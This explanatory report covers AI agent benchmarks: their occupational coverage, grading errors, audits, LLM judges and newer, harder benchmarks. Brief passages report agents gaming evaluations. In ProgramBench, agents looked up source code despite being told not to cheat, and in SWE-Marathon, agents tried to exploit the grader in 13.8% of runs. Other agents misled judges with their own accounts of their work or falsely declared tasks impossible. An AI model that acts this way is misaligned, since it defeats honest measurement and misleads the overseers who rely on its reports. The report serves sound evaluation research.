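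Wang and colleagues also give each benchmark a coverage score. The scores for fields of work all correspond to whole numbers out of O\*NET's 23 job families, so each score seems to be the share of families that the benchmark touches at all. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison using their own 55 subfields.

| Benchmark | Job families touched, out of 23 (Wang and colleagues) | Subfields covered, out of 55 (Sun and colleagues) |
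| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | 11 | 16 |
| GAIA | 11 | not mapped |
| WebArena | 9 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 9 | 6 |
| OSWorld | 7 | 5 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | not in the study | 55 |

The number of job families a benchmark covers is weak evidence of realism. GDPval and GAIA both cover 11, but GDPval consists of work deliverables that industry experts specified and human experts grade, while GAIA consists of short factual questions. A single question about a medical trial may be enough for a benchmark to count as covering healthcare.

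Coverage of 55 out of 55 subfields is even weaker evidence, because Sun and colleagues drew up the list of subfields themselves. They began with the same 1,016 O\*NET entries and kept occupations whose main output people can produce at a computer, with specialist knowledge, in a form that someone can evaluate objectively. Screening and merging near-duplicates left 117 occupations. Wang and colleagues, who asked only whether an occupation involved computer use, counted 743. Differences in how the two counts treat variants of an occupation can't explain most of the gap. The benchmark therefore covers every subfield on a list that was already limited to checkable work.

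It does correct some of the imbalance that Wang and colleagues found. Of the 122 tasks in version 1.1, 19 (16%) are in computing and mathematics and 16 are in engineering. The health and medicine group has 19 tasks, as does the business and finance group. But there are only two legal tasks, and management has no group of its own, though some of it may come under business. The physical and life sciences have 26 tasks, a far larger share than scientists' share of the workforce.

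The scores aren't weighted by employment or wages either, so a pass rate of 45.9% doesn't mean an agent can do 45.9% of computer-based work, or of any particular job. Agents work from a description and a folder of files, with no client or colleague to talk to, so the benchmark leaves out much the same interpersonal skills as its predecessors did.

### The case against admitting only checkable tasks

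Wang and colleagues argue that benchmark builders choose fields more for convenience than for economic importance, and give too much attention to work with clear instructions and easily verified results. They accept that this focus has helped methods improve quickly, but they worry that developers train agents towards whatever the benchmarks measure, and so neglect the work where better agents would matter most.

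Agents' Last Exam reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Its screening removes whole occupations, and its verifiability criterion removes decisions, such as what kind of game to make, from the remaining tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that management and legal work is technically difficult partly because its goals are ambiguous and its results are hard to verify. If agents perform worse on such work than on comparable checkable work, a benchmark that excludes it will overstate their readiness for professional use.

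Sun and colleagues defend their rule mostly on measurement grounds. LLM judges change between releases, which could alter the ranking of agents that haven't changed. A general question about whether a result looks right is also too imprecise to distinguish a nearly correct result from a correct one. Anyone who has an agent's files can rerun a code-based grader without paying for a model. Grading by human experts avoids some of these problems, but Sun and colleagues consider it too expensive.

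These are good reasons to grade with code wherever it works, and SWE-bench's problems show how quickly a ranking loses its meaning when the grading is unreliable. But they don't show that the checkable part of a profession is typical of the rest.

In the Snorkel AI talk, Sun and Han argued that because developers improve what benchmarks measure, a benchmark of real workflows should push agents towards useful work. If agents eventually saturate it, they said, that will mean the agents can do the work. Sun and Han were modest about the benchmark, saying that "Agent's First Exam" would have been a better name.

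The argument holds for the tasks as written. An agent that reliably passed them could take over a lot of skilled work, including work that now takes people weeks. But an expert and a team of engineers first had to prepare each task. They decided details such as which game to copy or which settings the mould should use, and stated exactly what counted as finished. An employer who wanted the same results would still need someone to do this preparation.

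## How is a long piece of work checked automatically, and how often is the check wrong?

The SWE-bench audits found both false passes, where the grader accepts wrong or incomplete work, and false fails, where it rejects correct work. Other kinds of grader make the same two mistakes. Some are much more prone to one than the other, so the method of checking affects whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low.

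### Comparing the result with a reference

The simplest grader compares the agent's short answer with the correct one, as GAIA's does, which works when the answer is a single fact or number. A grader that requires an exact match rejects correct answers that are worded or formatted differently. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that hidden assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. A looser grader checks only whether the reply contains the right string, so it would accept "not 1998" when the answer is 1998.

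If the agent's job is to change something, such as a flight booking, the grader can check the end state, as in τ-bench. A correct series of actions defines the target database, but Keren and colleagues note that an agent can reach it by any route, which is a big advantage for long tasks. The check wrongly fails an agent that reaches an acceptable state the builders didn't think of. It wrongly passes an agent when it covers too little, for instance if it confirms that the right file changed but misses damage to another.

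An end-state check can also run too early. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed actions in which a service acknowledged a request before carrying it out. In all 150 trials with a delay, the score at the end of the run differed from the score after the service had carried out the request. When two runs shared the same service, the first run's late write also changed the second run's score. They added the delays deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in real benchmarks. A grader can avoid these errors by waiting for every operation to finish and confirming that each run starts from a fresh state.

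Other graders compare a file with a reference copy. OSWorld does this for tasks in which the agent edits a document, spreadsheet or slides. The method suits edits with one correct outcome. It causes false fails if it counts differences that don't matter, like an extra blank row, and false passes if it skips the part that the agent got wrong. Because they distrusted these scripts, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) manually inspected every OSWorld run they used in *AJ-Bench*.

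The reference can be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that a revision of ELT-Bench, a data-engineering benchmark, left out whole columns because their reference values were unreliable. Replaying the reference solution doesn't always reveal such errors, because the replay can repeat them.

### Running tests, measurements and proofs

Tests suit software because they check how a program behaves, regardless of how it was written. They can go wrong by checking too little or by requiring details the task doesn't state, and SWE-bench's tests have done both.

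Random test inputs help only if they vary in the ways that matter. KernelBench, whose tasks involve writing fast code for graphics processors, compares the agent's code with a reference program on random inputs. The values changed from test to test, but the shape of the data and its layout in memory didn't. Zhu and colleagues re-examined one set of programs and found that KernelBench had overstated the share that were correct by about 31 percentage points.

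Some tasks have no single correct result, but the quality of a result can be measured, for example by the speed of a program or the accuracy of a prediction model. The grader measures this quantity and may compare it with a threshold. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. A separate evaluator computes every score on data the agent hasn't seen, without using the agent's own code.

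Grading against a threshold produces chance errors near the cutoff. Suppose a prediction model needs 80% accuracy to pass and is tested on 1,000 examples. The grader would wrongly fail a model with a true accuracy of 81% about one time in five, and wrongly pass a model with 79% about as often. The measured quantity may also be a poor measure of what the task is meant to test, in which case an agent can score well without doing the work properly.

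A formal proof checker comes closest to a grader without false passes. The agent writes its proof in a precise language, and the checker confirms that every step follows from the rules. If the checker accepts the proof, the formal statement is proved, and no reference proof is needed. The weak point is the translation of the problem into a formal statement. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, 2 minus 3 is 0 when both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can make a problem easier than the original or impossible to prove. An agent can also find a valid argument but fail because it can't write it out formally. The method suits mathematics and some properties of software, but not tasks such as judging a marketing plan.

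### Giving credit for parts of the work

Some graders award points for milestones. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a benchmark of 300 tasks involving office services, images and video, and conversations with simulated clients. In one task, the agent reviews eight scheduled computer jobs. Spotting a pair of jobs that clash earns 15% of the completion score, and spotting a job that is no longer needed earns 10%.

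Milestones suit long tasks because they show how far a failed agent got. But an agent can miss a milestone by taking a different route to a good result, and it can earn most of the points without producing anything usable. In Claw-Eval, an agent passes a task if it scores above 0.75. Completion counts for 80% of the score, and recovery from simulated service failures counts for 20%. The main experiments included no such failures, and every agent got full marks for recovery. An agent that broke no safety rule could therefore pass with a completion score of about 69%.

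An LLM judge reads the result, and often the record of the run, and grades the work against a rubric. It can assess reports, conversations and designs, which are hard to check with ordinary code. Its false passes often come from relying on the agent's account of what it did. In one run from *OSReward* (2026), a judge marked the task complete based on the agent's commentary, although a required command never appeared in the terminal. In another, a judge accepted a plausible spreadsheet formula and missed that it returned zero, although the data were clearly not zero. A judge can also fail good work by overlooking evidence or reading the rubric too strictly.

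### What grading errors do to a score

Let $p$ be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, $f$ the share of correct results that the grader rejects, and $a$ the share of wrong results that it accepts. Then

$$\text{observed pass rate} = p(1-f) + (1-p)a$$

Suppose $f$ is 10% and $a$ is 15%. For an agent that really completes 60% of the tasks, the observed rate is

$$0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.15 = 0.60$$

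The agent loses six points to false fails and gains six from false passes, so its score matches its true completion rate of 60%. A better agent that completes 70% of tasks gets 63 points from correct passes and 4.5 from false passes, for a score of 67.5%. The measured gap between the agents is therefore 7.5 points instead of 10, but anyone who checked only the first agent's score would conclude that the grader was accurate.

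The grader multiplies every gap by $1 - f - a$, which is 0.75 here, so detecting a gap with the same confidence takes about $1/0.75^2$, or 1.8, times as many tasks.

False fails matter most on a benchmark that agents have nearly solved, while false passes matter most on a new one that they mostly fail. With the same grader, an agent that completes 95% of the tasks loses 9.5 points to false fails and gains less than one point from false passes. An agent that completes only 5% scores nearly 19%, and about three quarters of its passes are false.

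These calculations assume that the grader's error rates are the same for every agent, which doesn't seem to be true of SWE-bench Verified. If two agents both complete 60% of the tasks but the grader accepts 15% of one agent's wrong results and 25% of the other's, they score 60% and 64%. Adding more tasks would not remove that false difference.

### What audits have found

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against a checklist in 2025 and found flawed outcome checks in seven. They also found problems with the tasks themselves in seven, such as shortcuts or requirements that no agent could meet. A flaw in these counts can affect a single task or half a benchmark.

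Their most quoted measurement is from τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%. The check is weak, but real agents' scores were not necessarily 38 points too high, because GPT-4o could still fail those tasks by granting the request, and an agent that refuses has often understood the policy.

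OSWorld had the opposite problem. Thirteen of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser had stopped working because the websites had changed since the builders wrote the checks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. That is the most the broken tasks could have lowered it, since they made up 28% of the Chrome tasks.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

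| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failed runs audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld (Verified) | Final state of the computer and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
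| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

About one in six of OSWorld's failure verdicts was wrong. In eight cases the agent had done the task in a way the checking script didn't recognize, and in two the task was broken. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

The samples are small, so the true rate for OSWorld could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 29%. WorkArena's clean result is encouraging for checks on structured records, but 24 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. The reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 runs that all of them labelled, the share of verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 8% for one model to 20% for one group of people.

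The false-fail rate $f$ is the share of correct results that the check marks as failures, so an audit of failed runs doesn't give it directly. If an agent scores 60% on OSWorld and 14% of its recorded failures are false fails, it has completed about 65.6% of the tasks (assuming all its passes are genuine). $f$ is then $5.6/65.6$, or 8.5%.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked passes, which Dong and colleagues did not. Its two annotators reviewed every run that OSWorld-Verified had passed in their setting and found no false passes. They then reviewed the failures of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One found 37 false fails and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. OSWorld's current scores are therefore probably too low. WebArena seems to have both false passes and false fails, since Zhu and colleagues found that its scores were 1.4 to 5.2 points too high.

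Reviewers also need strict rules, because an agent's own report can mislead them as easily as it misleads a judge. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers change a fail to a pass only if the agent demonstrably met the requirements. They rely first on the recorded state of the website and never accept a claim supported only by the agent's memory.

### Using language models to audit benchmarks

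Reviewing hundreds of tasks by hand is slow, so several teams now use AI agents instead. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model read each task's instructions, environment and grading files, and classified any fault as major if it made the task unsolvable and minor otherwise.

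The auditor reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, 20.6% of agent tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2%. About half the faults in safety and alignment concerned the evaluation itself, such as unreliable LLM judges or tests that covered too little.

An AI auditor also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 of the major faults it reported by hand and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% including partly correct findings. To test what the auditor misses, they used 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently decided to fix. An earlier version of the auditor, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and could also read records of agents' runs, found 14 of them.

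If those rates held everywhere, the false alarms and missed faults would roughly cancel out, and about 28% of tasks would actually be faulty. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different benchmarks and different versions of the auditor, but it suggests that the headline figure isn't greatly inflated.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an automated audit exactly matched 83.3% of the faults that experts had found in a set of biology tasks. In another science benchmark, it found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed. Auditing 50 tasks cost less than $15. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the best single model from that study matched 54% of the expert-identified faults in the biology set when working only from the task definitions.

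At that price, there is little reason to release a benchmark without such an audit. Deleting every task the auditor flags would be a mistake, because at least some of the findings are wrong and deleting a sound task can make the benchmark easier. A person can instead check the flagged tasks, which is much faster than checking the whole benchmark.

### Checking actions and logs as well as the end state

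Agents sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task, so Claw-Eval, like Terminal-Bench, keeps its grader separate from the agent. Claw-Eval also collects three records that the agent doesn't control: the actions the agent took, the logs of the services it used, and a snapshot of the environment at the end.

These records matter when an agent can reach a good result by unacceptable means. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a meeting, but the contact list contains three people called Zhang. The agent should ask which one is meant. If it emails any of them without asking, a simple program detects the message and sets the whole score to zero. Nine of the 14 models that Ye and colleagues tested scored zero on all three attempts. The benchmark has 125 such rules across 86 tasks.

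Ye and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system detected, and 15 of the 118 failures to recover from errors. Two people then reviewed the disputed cases without knowing which system had flagged them. They agreed with the full system on all 12 safety cases and on 13 of the 15 recovery cases.

The judge seems to have missed violations because it failed to apply a fixed rule, which a short program does reliably. The paper presents the misses as a danger of grading without seeing what the agent did, but the judge had the full conversation, including every action, and even the grader's source code. When Ye and colleagues added the service logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. A stronger model might well do better, and 27 violations is a small sample. But where someone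 can write a rule down exactly, there is no good reason to use a language model to apply it.

### Judges that can inspect the environment

Many requirements can't be reduced to a rule, so benchmarks still need judges. One way to improve these judges is to let them investigate. Shi and colleagues built AJ-Bench to test this on 516 runs from 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. For everything except web search, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the computer's final state, so that the judge could open files, query the database or look at the screen before deciding.

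They scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of accepted runs that really succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge accepted.

| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools helped both models by about 13 points, and most with office software. On slide presentations, GPT-5 mini improved from 45 to 76. More reasoning time didn't consistently help, but allowing more steps in the environment did, which suggests that the judges mainly lacked evidence.

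An F1 score of 72 or 77 may be only modestly better than accepting every run. A judge that accepts everything scores 67 when half the runs are successes, and Shi and colleagues describe part of their set as balanced. GPT-5 mini with tools scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro without them, so tools don't fully make up for a weaker model.

Other studies report higher agreement with people on easier or narrower checks. A judge in *ANCHOR* (2026) looked at the final state of the screen and agreed with human reviewers on 87 of 100 runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a judge operates a web application in a browser to see whether its features work. On tests of single features, it agreed with people 87% of the time, and its average score was almost identical to theirs. On tests of how features work together, its average score was five points higher than theirs. The people saw only the screenshots and actions the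 judge had recorded, so they couldn't catch a fault on a page it never opened.

Human labels can be wrong too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 runs that earlier annotators had labelled successful and rejected 8. In one, the task was to find an item with a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a screenshot from a phone. The paper also found that automatic judges agree with people less about whether an agent worked properly than about whether it succeeded, probably because judging how it worked is more subjective.

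*VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can check its own work when no answer key exists. The model makes ten attempts at a task, such as writing a financial report from a folder of documents, then compares the attempts and checks their claims against the source files. One part of the system investigates claims on which the attempts differ, and another looks for mistakes in claims that all ten share.

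In one illustration, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million and a third gives 120 million. The version history shows the lower figure comes from a draft. All three attempts give the currency as dollars, but the source file shows it should be euros. The system chooses the best attempt and can then correct it.

| Average score on five benchmarks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
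| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Attempt chosen by VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Chosen attempt after correction | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten according to the benchmark's grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Checking against the files clearly beats voting, but VeriHarness gets less than a third of the improvement that a perfect choice among the ten attempts would give. Voting does badly because attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes. On one benchmark, 34% of the values on which all ten of Opus 4.8's attempts agreed were wrong, according to the rubric. Where the attempts differed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

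The part of VeriHarness that checks unanimous claims never overturned a correct one, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of those misses, it had checked a correct step and the error was in a later one. A benchmark couldn't use VeriHarness as its grader in its current form, because the system picks the best attempt without scoring any of them.

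## How are harder benchmarks built, and do they last?

Making a task harder usually makes its result harder to check. A few tests can show that an agent repaired one function, but showing that it built a working spreadsheet program takes many more. Each extra test could also wrongly fail a correct program. Benchmark builders therefore look for difficult tasks with a reliable answer key.

### Rebuilding an existing program

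A finished program can serve as that key, because running it on any input shows the correct output. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode on this idea and launched it in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The agent gets a program's documentation and can run the program any number of times, but it can't see the code. It has to write its own program that produces exactly the same output.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages. All run from the command line, so the grader only has to compare text. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent can run its code against about two thirds of them while it works. The rest stay hidden, because an agent that saw every test could store the expected outputs in a table instead of writing the program. The agent solves a task only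 if all the tests pass.

The grader runs in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so an agent can't pass by calling it. Epoch AI also instructed an agent to cheat, and the agent never succeeded with the current setup.

One of the targets is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI help. The task still counts as unsolved because the best AI versions pass 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and fail on a rare case in a command for editing dates.

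At launch, Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Import AI (2026) quotes the builders' finding that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

In principle, this kind of benchmark can keep getting harder. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the same setup could cover anything from a ten-line utility to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. But he acknowledged that agents had already saturated many of the tasks from early in the project. METR staff also say that MirrorCode was partly saturated while it was still in development. In April, two months before the launch, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported evidence of AI doing "some weeks-long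 coding tasks".

The public leaderboard now leaves out the small programs. It uses 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages, and gives agents three attempts at each with a limit of seven days and 10 billion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If each of the 90 runs per model cost as much as the gotree run, testing one model would cost about $23,000. Some runs cost far more. One of the largest tasks took 19 days and $2,600 in an earlier test. Even then, the score would be imprecise, because with only 15 different programs, a score near 50% could have a standard error of up to 13 points.

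Contamination is also a concern, since most of the target programs are open source and models have probably seen their code. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they did seem to remember. Memorization may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the results.

### The same task with a score of zero

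In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) set agents almost the same task with 200 programs. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the construction. It compiled each program, tried it out and wrote tests, then looked for parts of the original code that the tests hadn't reached and wrote more. A filter removed any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

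When ProgramBench came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested solved any task. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Within a week, Lieret (2026) reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve a task. It solved the same task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python.

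Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode but zero on ProgramBench. The two benchmarks use different programs, but feedback probably explains much of the gap. ProgramBench hides all of its tests, so an agent never learns that its program is still wrong. Opus 4.7 made an average of 93 calls per task and spent $3.81, but it was allowed 1,000 steps, so it evidently stopped long before it had to.

When a program must pass every test to count as a success, the score can also stay at zero while agents improve a lot, and then rise suddenly. If an agent's program had a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 tests only 0.04% of the time. At 99.9% per test, it would pass them all 46% of the time. Real test results aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

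Some of the difficulty may also be unfair. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command missing from the documentation. But critics point to the task based on seqtk, a tool for handling DNA sequences. The tests for that task cover two commands that the agent's documentation leaves out, so an agent could find them only by guessing.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving agents internet access while telling them not to cheat. Nine AI judges reviewed each run, and a majority flagged cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, mostly because it had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three models that cheated most, so the team blocked internet access.

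Because construction is mostly automatic, the builders can add new programs with little work. But Yang and colleagues point out that the same method can produce training data, and *ProgramGym* (2026) describes training environments for this kind of task. Models that train on hundreds of rebuilding tasks should get better at rebuilding programs, perhaps more than they improve at other software work.

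### Projects of 40 to 400 hours

A benchmark can also consist of a few very large projects. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 for *SWE-Marathon* and estimate that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The projects include building a C compiler and building a working copy of Slack, the workplace chat program. Agents get 2 to 10 hours, depending on the project.

One set of tests can't cover a whole product, so the grader combines several kinds of checks. For the Slack copy, it runs 129 tests of the functions that other software would call, 11 tests of a connection to an older chat system and 3 tests of what happens after a crash. A separate AI agent then operates the finished program on screen and assesses how well the interface works. The final score is the lower of the test score and the agent's score, so a program with an attractive interface still fails if it loses messages.

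Eleven people wrote the 20 tasks. Before accepting each one, the team confirmed that the human-written reference solution passed and that an agent that did nothing failed. They also had another agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, and they read the records of a few trial runs to see whether failures came from the agent or from the task.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts at each task. The 1,300 runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens each. No combination solved more than 30% of the tasks. Agents often failed because they didn't check their own work, declared the task impossible or stopped too early. Better training or scaffolds might fix these failures fairly quickly, so the low scores don't guarantee that the benchmark will last.

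In 13.8% of runs, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the grader. Long tasks give agents more time to look for exploits, so the grader becomes harder to secure as the projects grow.

The published error bars are too narrow. Desai and colleagues treat the 100 attempts by each system as independent, which gives a standard error of about 4.6 points for a score of 30%. If each system either always solved a task or always failed it, the standard error would be about 10 points.

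### Chains of assignments across many applications

Real jobs often involve several programs and build on earlier work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes 120 tasks, each a chain of five assignments for the same professional role. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The benchmark has 19 simulated applications, and anything the agent changes in them carries over to later assignments.

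An AI agent grades the work by inspecting the submitted files and the state of the applications, then comparing them with criteria that more than 50 experts helped write. Each of the 16,125 criteria has a single expected outcome, but the grader can still misread the evidence.

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the chains. Those figures include a second try after feedback.

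Chaining makes the scores look worse than the agent's success rate on individual assignments. Suppose an agent passes each assignment it reaches with probability $p$. It completes the chain with probability $p^5$, and the share of all assignments it passes is

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}$$

The results are roughly what we'd expect from an agent that succeeds at each step with probability $p = 0.747$. Such an agent would complete 23.3% of the chains, matching the observed rate, and pass 45% of all assignments, close to the actual 47.7%. If $p$ rose to 0.9, the agent would complete 59% of the chains.

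The grader's mistakes compound in the same way. If it wrongly rejected 5% of good submissions and allowed no second try, a perfect agent would complete only 77% of the chains.

OSWorld 2.0 also tests work across several applications, and agents have already made a lot of progress on it. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in September 2026, so it won't take many more generations of models to saturate the benchmark.

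### Higher standards for the same kind of work

Some benchmark builders keep the task format but require more of each solution. In October 2026, Cognition, a software company that sells the coding agent Devin, replaced its FrontierCode 1.1 benchmark with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The new version's reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, and its grading criteria cover more aspects of correctness and design. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total.

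| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

The six scores span 21.6 points on the new version, up from 7.6 on the old one. The best model lost only 9 points, so the revision did more to separate the leaders from the rest than to leave room for higher scores. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are still less than 3 points apart.

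### Generating tasks from their solutions

Writing tasks by hand is slow, and a task's author can easily misjudge the correct outcome. A safer method is to start with a solution and build the task around it. Keren and colleagues did this for customer service tasks with their method TASTE, published in May 2026.

They begin with sequences of actions, such as looking up a customer, finding a flight and changing a booking. A simple statistical model proposes these sequences one action at a time, and a language model judges whether each sequence could solve a realistic request. The statistical model keeps separate counts for sequences that passed and failed this judgement. It then chooses the next action $t$ with a probability that depends on both:

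$$P(t \mid \text{context}) \propto \left(\frac{S^{+}(t \mid \text{context})}{S^{-}(t \mid \text{context})^{\lambda}}\right)^{T}$$

The context is the last few actions, $S^{+}$ is how often $t$ follows them in plausible sequences, and $S^{-}$ is how often it follows them in implausible ones. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the implausible sequences count, and $T$ controls how strongly the model favours the best options.

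Suppose that after a cancellation, "change the booking" is the next action in 2% of plausible sequences and 20% of implausible ones, while "send a voucher" is next in 10% of both. With $\lambda$ and $T$ set to 1, the plausible-to-implausible ratios are 0.1 and 1, so the model picks the voucher ten times as often.

Keren and colleagues generate 2,000 sequences, group similar ones together and keep one from each group so that the benchmark doesn't repeat the same few patterns. A language model then invents a customer and database records to fit each sequence. Running the sequence on that database gives the correct end state. Finally, the researchers make the task harder by adding distractions, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants.

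Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the three parts of τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench, but only between 28% and 61% on the generated tasks. These tasks also contain more than twice as many different combinations of actions.

The team keeps a task only if an agent can solve its basic version with hints, which ties the tasks to what current models can do with help. Generated tasks can therefore stay a little ahead of the agents, but probably not far ahead.

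### Renewing the tasks

Other benchmarks take new problems from recent material, so that models can't have seen the answers in training. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes an automated version of SWE-bench's method, which finds merged pull requests, builds the software environment for each and filters out unsuitable problems. This process produced 32,079 tasks from 3,617 codebases in 20 programming languages, with no manual checking. Given the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, we should expect a substantial share of those tasks to have unfair or incomplete tests.

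Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on SWE-rebench's January 2026 task set, with 52.9%, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*. The same model scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination of the older benchmark may explain some of that gap, but the new problems could also be harder.

Renewed sets also tend to be small. The January set probably had 48 tasks, because the shares of problems that models solved at least once in five attempts all match whole numbers out of 48. The page lists a standard error of 1.06 points for Opus 4.6, which seems to cover only variation between attempts. The standard error would be between 5 and 7 points if it also covered the chance variation in which problems appeared that month. GPT-5.2, with 51.7%, was therefore effectively tied with Opus 4.6.

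*LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) renews its tasks from questions that people ask online. Most of these questions have no single right answer, so annotators rewrite them until they do. Two people then answer each question independently, and a third settles any disagreement. The first release has 374 tasks. The best agent, Manus, scored 35.3% and people scored 69.3%, but the tests used systems from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

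Replacing a test's problems regularly, like keeping them private, works only against memorization. It also makes progress harder to follow, since a score can fall from one month to the next just because the new problems are harder. A fixed benchmark keeps scores comparable but becomes saturated. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, and Vals AI, a company that tests models, now lists the benchmark as archived.

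### What happens when models know more than the people who write the answers?

Most of these benchmarks depend on people who know what a correct result looks like. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang argue that benchmarks run out of ground truth once models surpass the people who write it. When an agent and an expert disagree today, the agent is usually wrong. If the agent were better than the expert, it would be hard to tell which of them was wrong, and asking a second expert might not help.

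Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known algebra problem from 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around a point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some other set of polynomials reverses the map.

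By July 2026, mathematicians using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it involves calculating the determinant with routine algebra to confirm that it is constant, then confirming that the map gives the same result for two different inputs, which no reversible map can do. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

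Neither writing nor grading this problem requires knowing the answer. The same is true of formal proofs. Someone has to state the theorem correctly, but a proof checker such as Lean can then confirm a proof that no human has thought of.

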